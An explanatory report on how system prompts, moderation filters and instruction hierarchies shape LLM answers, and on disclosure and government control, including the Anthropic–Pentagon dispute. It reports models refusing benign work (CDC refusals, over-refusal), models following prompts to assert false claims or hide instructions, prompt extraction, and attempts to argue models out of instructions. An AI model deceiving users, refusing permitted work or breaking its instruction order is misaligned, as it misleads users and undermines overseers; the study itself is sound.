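# System prompts and content moderation in large language models: effects on factual accuracy and safety, and accountability to public agencies

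## What system prompts and moderation filters are, and who controls them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned in training from a very large body of writing. Companies that offer such a model usually place written instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. They also run moderation filters, which are separate checks that block, replace or redirect the user's input or the model's output. A company can change either without retraining the model, and often does so without telling anyone.

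Several parties can influence these settings. The developer, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), trains the model. A deployer offers the model to users inside a product and can add its own instructions and filters. A public agency buys access from a vendor, which may be the developer, a reseller or an integrator that assembles a system from other firms' parts. A December 2025 White House memorandum includes system prompts and safety filters among the things a US federal agency may ask about, so procurement officers now have a practical reason to know where each setting is and who can see it.

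### One question, six layers

Suppose a county government runs a chatbot on its website, using a commercial model, and a resident asks it, "Was there widespread fraud in the 2020 US election?" Recounts, audits and court cases found isolated offences but no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information and that chatbots are getting voting facts wrong.

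The message may first pass through an input filter, which is usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a simple rule such as a list of words. If the county has set a rule about elections, the resident gets a stock reply or a link to the election office, and the model never receives the question. Filters can also act in ways the resident is less likely to notice. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the published instructions for its consumer chat product as of 1 September, lists six reminders that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or another condition holds. The company appends at least one of them to the user's own message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a router that moves conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model. The developer can run such checks on any model it hosts, and the deployer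 can run its own checks first. The resident sees the reply but cannot be sure which component produced it.

The developer's system prompt comes next. Anthropic instructs Fable 5.1 to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics and to give a fair overview of existing positions instead. The model may decline to give a one-word answer on a complex or contested issue, and it should admit ignorance where it has no real basis for a fact. If the model treats the fraud question as contested, the resident may get a survey of opinions when the model could have answered "no".

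Only the developer can change this text, and how much of it the public can see varies. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, praises Anthropic for publishing past and current consumer prompts, but notes that the company leaves out those for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. For the chat product, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives one version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. The page omits the versions used when web search is on. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts the full prompt of the earlier Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, of which about 2,500 concern safety and user wellbeing. That count relies on prompts that outsiders extracted from the products, a method AI World advises readers to treat with caution.

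The deployer's prompt comes third, and it can settle the matter by itself. Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety*, a guide for companies that build on Google's models, offers a sample prompt for an online retailer's assistant. The sample strictly prohibits any discussion of politics, along with religion, vaccines and several other subjects, and supplies a fixed sentence of refusal. A county that copied it would have a chatbot that turned the fraud question away. A deployer can also choose a side. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, one example has a customer instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The approved reply to a user who asks for the model's belief is a flat "No", with reasons. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction, and generally allows this kind of customisation.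 (OpenAI calls such a customer a "developer"; in the terms used here it is a deployer.)

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) diagrams these prompt layers as a supply chain, then tests how the placement of information affects bias. In the diagram, the developer's prompt asks for a helpful assistant, the deployer's asks for healthy recipes, and the user asks what to cook. Each layer narrows the answer, and authority runs from developer to deployer to user. Most parties see only the text they contributed, and in some chains there may be nobody well placed to know all the prompts. Asking the model does not solve this, because some vendors instruct it not to disclose its instructions. Neumann and colleagues cite a sample prompt from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service that tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

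A deployed system usually includes more than the prompts shown in the diagram. A search tool or the county's own document store may supply text on the 2020 election, and the model's answer will shift depending on whether that text comes from an official audit or a page alleging fraud. The deployer picks the tool and the document collection, but whoever edits a web page controls what the model reads there. A resident can check the retrieved text only if the product displays its sources.

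The model then produces an answer. What it has retained about 2020 is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. With a hosted model, only the developer can change the weights or swap in a new version, and customers depend on the developer to announce the change. Some run-time settings also matter. One is thinking time, the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies, which is set separately from any prompt or filter. OpenAI disclosed that a change on 10 January 2026 had unintentionally lowered the "extended" thinking time of one ChatGPT model. Users who chose that level got less reasoning than before until the company restored the setting on 4 February.

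Last, an output filter may inspect the finished text and let it through, cut it off or replace it with a standard message. The company hosting the model usually controls the filter and its threshold, though a deployer can sometimes adjust some settings. The resident sees only the result.

### How a system prompt gets its priority

Software joins the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the user's message into one sequence of text, with markers that show which part came from which source, and the model processes the whole sequence together. If the system prompt takes priority over the user's message, that is because developers have trained the model to respond that way.

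In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with administrator privileges, because text from any stranger could take control of the model. They proposed training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's current ranking begins with root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Below them, in order, are OpenAI's system messages, the deploying customer's instructions, the user's instructions and loose defaults. Retrieved text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it, although OpenAI wants the model to use them as information. Other schemes divide the levels differently. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has five levels, including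 one for per-user settings between the deployer's prompt and the user's message.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the sources of instruction from the highest rank to the lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that would satisfy source i. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains any response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

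Suppose the county requires every answer about elections to include a link to the state election office. A resident who asks for a short answer gets one with the link, which satisfies both the resident and the county. If a resident demands only the word "yes", no response can satisfy both, so the model follows the county's requirement instead.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages meant to make the model in training break a higher-ranking instruction. A short program graded each response, and the training rewarded those that followed the instruction. On one test of conflicts between system message and user, the share of correct outcomes for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 84% to 95%. Robustness against human attackers who adapted their approach rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. For conflicts between OpenAI's own system message and the deployer's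 instructions, the share of correct outcomes stayed at 86%. Even after this training, the model followed the order of priority most of the time, but not always.

Other models follow system prompts much less reliably. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's hosted filters. They gave each model 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to reply in a data format and to reply in plain prose, with one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Without a conflict, every model followed its instruction at least 94% of the time. With one, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. Three of the eight models followed the system prompt less often than they would have followed the same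 instruction if both had been in the user's message. For two others, it made almost no difference where the instruction was placed. One of those two, Google's Gemma-3-27B, has a template with no separate place for a system prompt, so the text goes into the user's turn, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues consider a plausible cause. The tests covered only format, wording and style, which a program can check, so they don't show how the same models would handle a conflict over a political fact. An agency that downloads a model and writes a careful system prompt still cannot assume the model will follow it.

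### Training, prompting and filtering

A developer that wants a different answer to the fraud question can retrain the model, reword the system prompt or adjust a filter. Retraining changes the model's weights, so the effect is present wherever the model is used. A system prompt does not change the weights and affects only the conversations that include it. A filter is separate from the model and checks text entering or leaving it. If the filter blocks an answer, the model has still produced that answer.

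Google Cloud describes instructions as a way to steer the model and filters as a barrier against motivated attacks. It reports from its own testing that well-written instructions are often more effective than filters at producing safe output, but it gives no figures. A user may be able to argue the model out of following an instruction, because the argument and the instruction are part of the same text. Arguing is less likely to work on a filter, which takes no part in the conversation, but a filter that sorts text by category may miss the purpose of a request.

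In practice, developers use system prompts to make up for weaknesses in a model. When Anthropic assessed its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found that some responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse, and it saw room for improvement in parts of child safety. It largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site. By itself, that update protects only people who use the site, not customers who access the same models another way.

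### Why one model gives several answers

The main alternative way to use a model is through the API, the programming interface that lets other companies' software call it. Anthropic states that updates to its consumer prompt do not apply to the API, so a county that builds on the API starts without the passages on political even-handedness and has to write its own. However, OpenAI can insert system messages into API traffic, and it says that customers who build on the API may not know that these messages exist or what they contain.

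OpenAI's promises also differ between its own products and its API. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never intentionally using system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT and its other first-party products. It encourages API customers to follow the same principles but does not require them to. The available models can also differ. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged.

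An agency may also run its own instance, a separate deployment with its own prompt, documents and safeguards, so its filters can differ from those on other deployments. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model; it offers Fable to the general public with extra safety measures for capabilities that could be used to cause harm, and Mythos to approved organisations without those measures. On its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Anthropic invites teams in cybersecurity and the life sciences to apply for adjusted safeguards if the standard ones interfere with legitimate work. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no hosted filter and must install its own if it wants one.

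The fraud question could therefore get a cautious overview from the consumer product, a direct "no" from the API and a refusal from the county's website on the same day, even though all three use the same model weights. To find out how the county's chatbot answers, a tester has to query it directly.

### Accuracy, refusal and safety

Comparing such answers requires measures that keep different failures apart. Factual accuracy is agreement with the best available evidence, and over a set of questions it is the share that the model answers correctly. Abstention means declining to give a factual answer because the model does not know it. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly:

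hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions)

A prompt could improve one of these figures while worsening another, as an invented example shows. A model told always to answer gets 60 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. Its hallucination rate is 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. Told to admit ignorance, the same model gets 55 right and 9 wrong, and abstains on 36, for a rate of 9 ÷ 45, or 20%. Accuracy falls by five points, and wrong answers fall by three quarters. OpenAI would prefer the second result, since it ranks abstaining above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one. The hallucination rate is misleading when read alone, because a model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions scores 100%.

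Over-refusal is a separate fault, which Anthropic defines as refusing to respond to benign prompts. The term also fits when a filter does the blocking. To the resident, an over-refusal can look the same as an abstention, which reflects a gap in what the model knows. But an over-refusal withholds something the model could have supplied, so the remedy is to change the instructions or the filter.

Measures of accuracy apply only to questions that have a correct answer. Contested questions, on which informed people disagree about values or how to read the evidence, have no answer key. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its instructions, which call for evidence from reliable sources on questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and for context without a stance on questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal. A factual question remains factual even when it is politically divisive.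 Whether fraud was widespread in the 2020 election is a factual question, so a chatbot that presents it as an open debate has made a factual error, even if the answer sounds balanced. How strictly states should check voters' identity is a contested question because it involves a trade-off between values.

Accuracy and safety are also different. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous. The retailer's refusal to discuss politics is safe but gives the resident no information. A polite paragraph falsely claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election could pass a filter for hate speech, violence and sexual content, because none of those categories covers false claims.

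A model can have the correct information and still give a false answer, because a prompt can ask for one. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a deployer can override, but only with an explicit instruction. In one example from the *Model Spec*, a deployer does not want users to learn that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is that Fred is not sure. OpenAI adds that a deployer who uses outputs to mislead people may be breaching its usage policies, which leaves enforcement to OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than its other recent models with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false.

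## The case for vendor discretion and the case for disclosure

Vendors have reasons to control system prompts and filters themselves and to keep some of the details private. Researchers and campaigners reply that people who rely on a model should be able to find out what the vendor has told it to do.

### Reasons for vendor discretion

Vendors can correct system prompts quickly. Training often takes weeks or months, according to *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI. A system prompt goes out with every new conversation, so a revision takes effect as soon as the vendor deploys it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. A later model, Claude Opus 5, had no record of these events in its training data, so Anthropic described them in the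 model's system prompt and told it not to deny that the suspension had happened. Willison's running collection of blog notes, *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, quotes this notice and a July 2025 statement from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. xAI had found two faults in Grok 4 and edited its prompts to address them.

Both companies published the corrected text, so the need to act quickly does not justify hiding an edit afterwards, though it is a good argument against making a vendor wait for permission before editing a prompt.

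The argument for secrecy is that published details help people get around the safeguards. Someone who knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them. Anthropic also applies this reasoning to what Claude may tell a user. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of a page that carries the prompt in English, instructs Claude to explain a child-safety refusal by naming the principle. Claude is not to reveal which cues it noticed or where the limit lies, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it".

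The text of a system prompt can also be worth money. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it, from instructions that it wrote with teachers and scientists. Willison was struck that a company could create an entire product feature this way. A competitor with the text could copy much of the work. Breunig (2026) adds in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* that successive versions of a prompt reveal product design decisions. They may also reveal legal concerns. Anthropic added a long passage against reproducing song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison (2026) doubts in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the timing was a coincidence.

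But companies do not always treat prompts as valuable secrets. Willison obtained what appears to be the study-mode prompt by asking ChatGPT for it, and got the same text from several different requests. OpenAI and the French developer Mistral publish the prompts of their command-line programming tools.

Finally, a vendor can argue that customers should judge a model by its answers rather than by how it produces them. OpenAI comes close to this position when it calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants and leaves out most of how the company produces it, since those details may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Alongside the Spec, OpenAI released test scenarios that measure how well its models comply. On this view, a county that wants its chatbot to answer the 2020 fraud question correctly can ask the chatbot and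 check the reply. The county might learn less from reading the prompt, because models differ widely in how reliably they follow prompts.

### Reasons for disclosure

The first argument for disclosure is that hidden text can change answers in ways users cannot detect. Neumann and colleagues tested this with six commercial models and 50 descriptions of demographic groups, drawn largely from the categories that EU data-protection law singles out. They told each model who its audience was, for example a Christian, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked it to describe various groups of people and measured how positive or negative the descriptions were. In a second experiment, the models ranked groups in 40 scenarios about who should receive a resource.

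All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the information was in the system prompt rather than the user message, and the gap was wider for larger models. In the ranking task, system prompts could also shift the results further from the baseline than user messages did. A single user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with, so Neumann and colleagues consider the resulting harms "beyond the user's ability to detect or correct". They wrote the test prompts themselves because they had no access to the developers' prompts. Their results therefore show that the placement of a fact can matter, but they are not evidence that any vendor's hidden prompt has this effect.

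Neumann and colleagues conclude that AI audits must include system prompts. This would require less than publication, because an auditor could read the prompts in confidence. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, similarly provides for confidential disclosure. Its signatories commit to including the system prompt in a "Model Report", which goes to the EU's AI Office and not to the public.

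Deployers also complain that they cannot see everything the developer adds to their requests. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right one, although nothing in his request contained it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own message, which the customer's prompt did not replace. Willison did not object to the practice itself, but he wanted to know "everything that is being fed into the model".

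The main argument for full publication is deterrence. The AI Futures Project made this argument in a 2025 essay, written after an instruction about South Africa had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. The group argues that the system prompt is the easiest place for an employee or an impulsive chief executive to bias a model, and that if the prompt is public, "they can't do this without everyone knowing". It worries more about subtler cases, such as a chatbot that steers users towards its owner's opinions or recommends an advertiser's antidepressant to someone who is sad. It wants governments to consider requiring publication, and suggests that a mandate in any large market would in practice bind companies everywhere.

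A patient manipulator could avoid such a rule by training the bias into the model. The AI Futures Project concedes this, so it also asks companies to publish their behaviour specifications, which set out the values they train for. A false specification would still deceive readers, but more people inside the company would have to keep quiet about it.

Publication also lets outsiders notice changes that the company has not announced. Willison runs a program that checks Anthropic's published prompts every day and marks each difference word by word. A second program summarises the differences using an OpenAI model, because Willison did not trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. According to the summary of changes between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic had dropped several rules meant to keep users from becoming dependent on Claude, including one against inviting them to continue a conversation.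 The new prompt still includes an instruction not to press a user who is ready to leave. Readers can check both points in a few minutes because Anthropic publishes earlier versions as well as the latest one.

### What the developers publish

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, examined nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of deployed models. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from the previous November's edition, also found only those two. The table combines the 2026 findings with the companies' own pages and Willison's notes.

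| Developer | Published | Left out | Change history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for claude.ai and the mobile apps; a "constitution" describing Claude's intended values | Instructions for tools, memory and web search; prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork; the wording of reminders that classifiers trigger | Dated versions, going back to Claude 3 |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok on its website and on X; text that xAI adds to API requests | Some instructions that were in use in July 2025; a detailed behaviour specification | Public repository, last updated in December 2025 as of June 2026 |
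| OpenAI | The Model Spec and test prompts for it; instructions for Codex, its programming tool | ChatGPT's system prompts; the messages it adds to API requests | Successive versions of the Spec, but none for ChatGPT's prompts |
| Google | Sample safety instructions for companies that build on its models | Gemini's own system prompts; a detailed behaviour specification | None for Gemini's prompts |
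| Meta | A commitment to publish a model specification | System prompts; as of June 2026, the promised specification | None for its prompts |

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its chat product but withholds the one for its programming tool, while OpenAI does the reverse. Neither choice fits a general rule that prompts are too sensitive to release.

Even Anthropic's archive is incomplete. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, and got back detailed rules for using it. According to the reply, the rules came from blocks that Anthropic adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but other facts support this one. Anthropic calls the published texts "core" prompts, and the 25,000-word prompt that outsiders extracted for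 Fable 5 is several times as long as the published prompt for Fable 5.1.

xAI describes its repository, a public folder on the code-sharing site GitHub, as containing prompts for the Grok assistant and for the bot that answers posts on X. It has one advantage over Anthropic's archive, because it includes text that xAI adds to API requests. The company began publishing after two unauthorised prompt changes in 2025 and promised regular updates. By June 2026 it had gone about half a year without one. Willison has called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That overlooks xAI, though a repository that old is a poor guide to what Grok runs on today.

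OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, but does not disclose the instructions ChatGPT currently receives. It says, for example, that ChatGPT should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. The Future of Life Institute puts its length at about 28,000 words and counts six versions between May 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI placed the text in the public domain in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and acknowledges that they do not yet fully match it. It also states that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

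Google and Meta offer less to assess. The instructions Google Cloud publishes are templates for customers, so the county could copy them without learning anything about Gemini's own prompt. Meta has promised a specification that will cover honesty, refusals and values, and a later report on how well its models adhere to it. Nobody could hold Meta to those details until it published the specification.

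Government and enterprise products are largely missing from these disclosures. Anthropic's archive covers its website and mobile apps, and the Future of Life Institute lists no government version of Grok among the contents of xAI's repository.

### Whether secrecy adds security

Secrecy protects a prompt only from people who cannot extract it. AI World reports that extraction has become harder, but outsiders still maintain a large public collection of copied prompts. A determined attacker can work from an imperfect copy by testing guesses against the live product, whereas a procurement officer needs the authentic text. Partial secrecy may therefore hinder the officer more than the attacker.

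When Anthropic first decided to publish its system prompts, some people in the industry warned that criminals could benefit. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported those warnings but judged that the decision had not significantly increased the threat. Figures on successful attacks before and after publication would be better evidence than either opinion. Anthropic's later experience is mildly reassuring because it has kept publishing and, in its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, still described its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But it does not publish all of those safeguards. The Fable 5.1 prompt names a "cyber_warning" reminder, and Anthropic gives neither its wording nor the conditions that trigger it.

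Anthropic's practice suggests a workable boundary between secrecy and disclosure. A list of trigger phrases, or the score at which a classifier blocks a message, would directly help someone trying to get past the filter, but an instruction to present both sides of a political question would not. The AI Futures Project accepts a similar limit and would let companies black out dangerous passages, such as a list of little-known bomb-making methods, if they explained the omission and had outside experts confirm that the hidden text contained nothing else of concern. The security argument is strong for filter settings and dangerous passages, but weak for the parts of a prompt that govern accuracy and political balance.

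### Whether tests can replace disclosure

A test measures the combined effect of training, prompts and filters, which is what the user experiences. It can also expose a bad instruction that nobody outside the company has read. In 2024, Google's image generator depicted Vikings, American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black and brown people. Users could see the mistake in the pictures, but the explanation came from a line in the prompt that called for varied ethnicities and told the model not to reveal the guideline.

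That error was easy to spot because it affected ordinary requests. An instruction about one company or one politician might affect only a few questions in a million, and a tester would have to guess the topic to find it. Someone with the full text could find it by reading. OpenAI designed its test suite to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples, which is a reasonable way to track general progress but not to search for rare instructions. A failed test also does not reveal the cause, because a hidden instruction can produce the same wrong answer as training that lags behind the Spec.

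Models are harder still to test on contested questions, which have no answer key. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Bias to Positionality* that "bias" always means deviation from some standard, and that there is no such standard for general use of a language model. They would ask instead what position a model takes and who is responsible for it. Training data, later tuning, the system prompt, the application and the conversation all shape that position. By this argument, a company should state the position it has chosen and let others dispute it. A tester can show that a chatbot favours stricter voter-identity checks, but only disclosure can show whether its deployer asked for that.

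Disclosing a system prompt cannot replace testing, since nobody can tell from the text alone how a model will apply it. An agency that has to choose between them should test first, because testing examines the answers residents receive. It will then need the prompt to explain a bad result and find out whose instruction to change.

### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

Publication helps only if the text is current and complete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, Willison read xAI's prompt repository and picked out two lines as the likely cause. xAI then blamed other wording, which had never been in the repository. Willison pointed to the manual process behind the repository and urged xAI to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

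The AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to deter companies from publishing one prompt and secretly using another. It argues that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in a biscuit, but most do not because regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more severely than silence. It would add legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures are a fair response to fake prompts, but they do much less about omissions. Anthropic makes no false statement when it publishes a "core" prompt and leaves out the blocks that follow, nor does a company whose prompt repository shows an old date.

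Even a complete and current archive of consumer system prompts might not show an agency the instructions its own chatbot follows. The county's chatbot runs through the API, so its answers depend on the county's instructions, anything its integrator has added and whatever the developer inserts. Of the five developers, only xAI has published text that it inserts into API requests.

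## The case for agency control and the case for limits on government

The main argument for letting public agencies control the prompts and filters on their own tools is that agencies answer to voters. If a county's chatbot sends a resident to the wrong polling place, the resident will complain to the county. Voters can replace the officials who bought the chatbot, but they have no vote on the company that trained the model. The argument for limits is that officials may use this control to promote their own opinions, and that a change made for one agency may affect everyone else who uses the model.

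### What agencies want to control

Default settings that vendors choose for the general public can obstruct an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but the agency had to wait for a company to decide that its questions were legitimate.

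Usage policies, the contract terms in which a vendor lists forbidden uses, raise a harder problem. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, his under secretary, said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could not sensibly wait for that call. Congress and the courts already restrict what the state may do, and on this view a company has no mandate to add its own restrictions.

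Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that legislators had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind, so "lawful" could cover things they had never considered. These are good reasons for a vendor to decline a sale, but they do not give it authority over military policy. Amodei did not claim that authority, and wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

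A buyer may also specify what it buys. The county can require every answer about voting to include a link to the election office and reject any product that doesn't. Even groups that support Anthropic accept most of this. In *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and four other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute, concede that the Pentagon generally has leeway to choose its contractors, though they suspect its motive in this case. The disagreement is over what a buyer may demand and what it may do to a vendor that refuses.

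### Executive Order 14319

In July 2025, President Trump used federal purchasing to set requirements for the content of models' answers. His Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agency heads to buy only language models built in line with two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

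Under that exception, a federal chatbot can give a one-sided answer to someone who asks for the best case against voter-identity checks. A vendor may also be able to keep a slant that it discloses. Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. In this respect, the second principle works more like a disclosure rule than a ban on opinions. But the order does not settle who must receive the documents, and a prompt that a vendor shows to a procurement officer in confidence is not "readily accessible" to the person using the chatbot.

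The order's first example is the image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Trump attributes the fault to training, although the explanation described in the previous section came from a line in a hidden prompt. Disclosing the prompt could have exposed that line without any change to the model.

New federal contracts must include both principles. If a vendor breaches them and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and left the detailed terms to guidance, which the budget office issued in the December 2025 memorandum. The order applies only to federal agencies, so the county does not have to follow it.

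### Whether "neutral" has a test

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, argued in a Jewish World Review story that Trump's order is not itself neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Its definition of DEI includes the incorporation of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", with no matching list of right-leaning concepts. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, called the order "clearly intended as viewpoint discrimination" in TechCrunch's *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train their models*. R Street, a free-market think tank that welcomed most of Trump's AI plan, also saw a risk of government overreach.

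Two successive administrations have defined the fault in AI in opposite ways. According to Brookings, President Biden's order on AI warned that careless use could worsen inequality and discrimination, while President Trump treats Biden's emphasis on equity as the ideology that agencies must keep out of AI. A vendor that tuned a model to satisfy one president could displease the next.

Supporters of the order can answer that vendors have no neutral standard either. Murray-Rust and colleagues argued that no such standard exists for general use of a language model. Supporters can therefore argue that somebody has to choose a position, and that elected officials have a better claim than a company to choose one for government tools. Truth-seeking is also easier to test than neutrality, because an agency can compile factual questions with well-established answers and count a model's errors.

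This defence works for the 2020 fraud question but less well for the concepts on Trump's list, which mix facts and values. For example, researchers can test whether employers treat identical job applications differently according to the applicant's race, but people disagree about what a government should do about the result. A vendor anxious to keep its contract might make its model avoid both the factual question and the policy question. Yet Trump also counts the suppression of facts about race or sex as a form of DEI, so avoidance could itself be a breach. The vendor would have to guess whether the agency was more likely to punish it for answering such questions or for avoiding them.

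Officials could also use the truth-seeking principle to impose a falsehood. Trump has for years claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election, and the agency heads he appoints decide whether a model is truthful enough to buy. Applied honestly, his order would require a model to answer that fraud did not cost him the election. An official under pressure could label that answer partisan, and the order provides no independent body to overrule the official. It also gives vendors no right they could enforce in court, so they would have to rely on their contracts or the Constitution. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) warns that the policy will promote censorship and make AI less reliable. The risk described here gives that warning some weight, though it is not evidence of what agencies have done.

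### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over permitted uses, not ideological balance. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Its terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

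In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Anthropic responded that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It received the formal designation on 4 March, and Amodei (2026) announced a court challenge in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

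The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The older statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. Michael had first warned that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the Pentagon was arguing instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they use it.

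The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result in a 2–1 decision on 25 September, under a broader 2018 statute that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the decision in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, and doubted that Congress had meant to reach a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have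 to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

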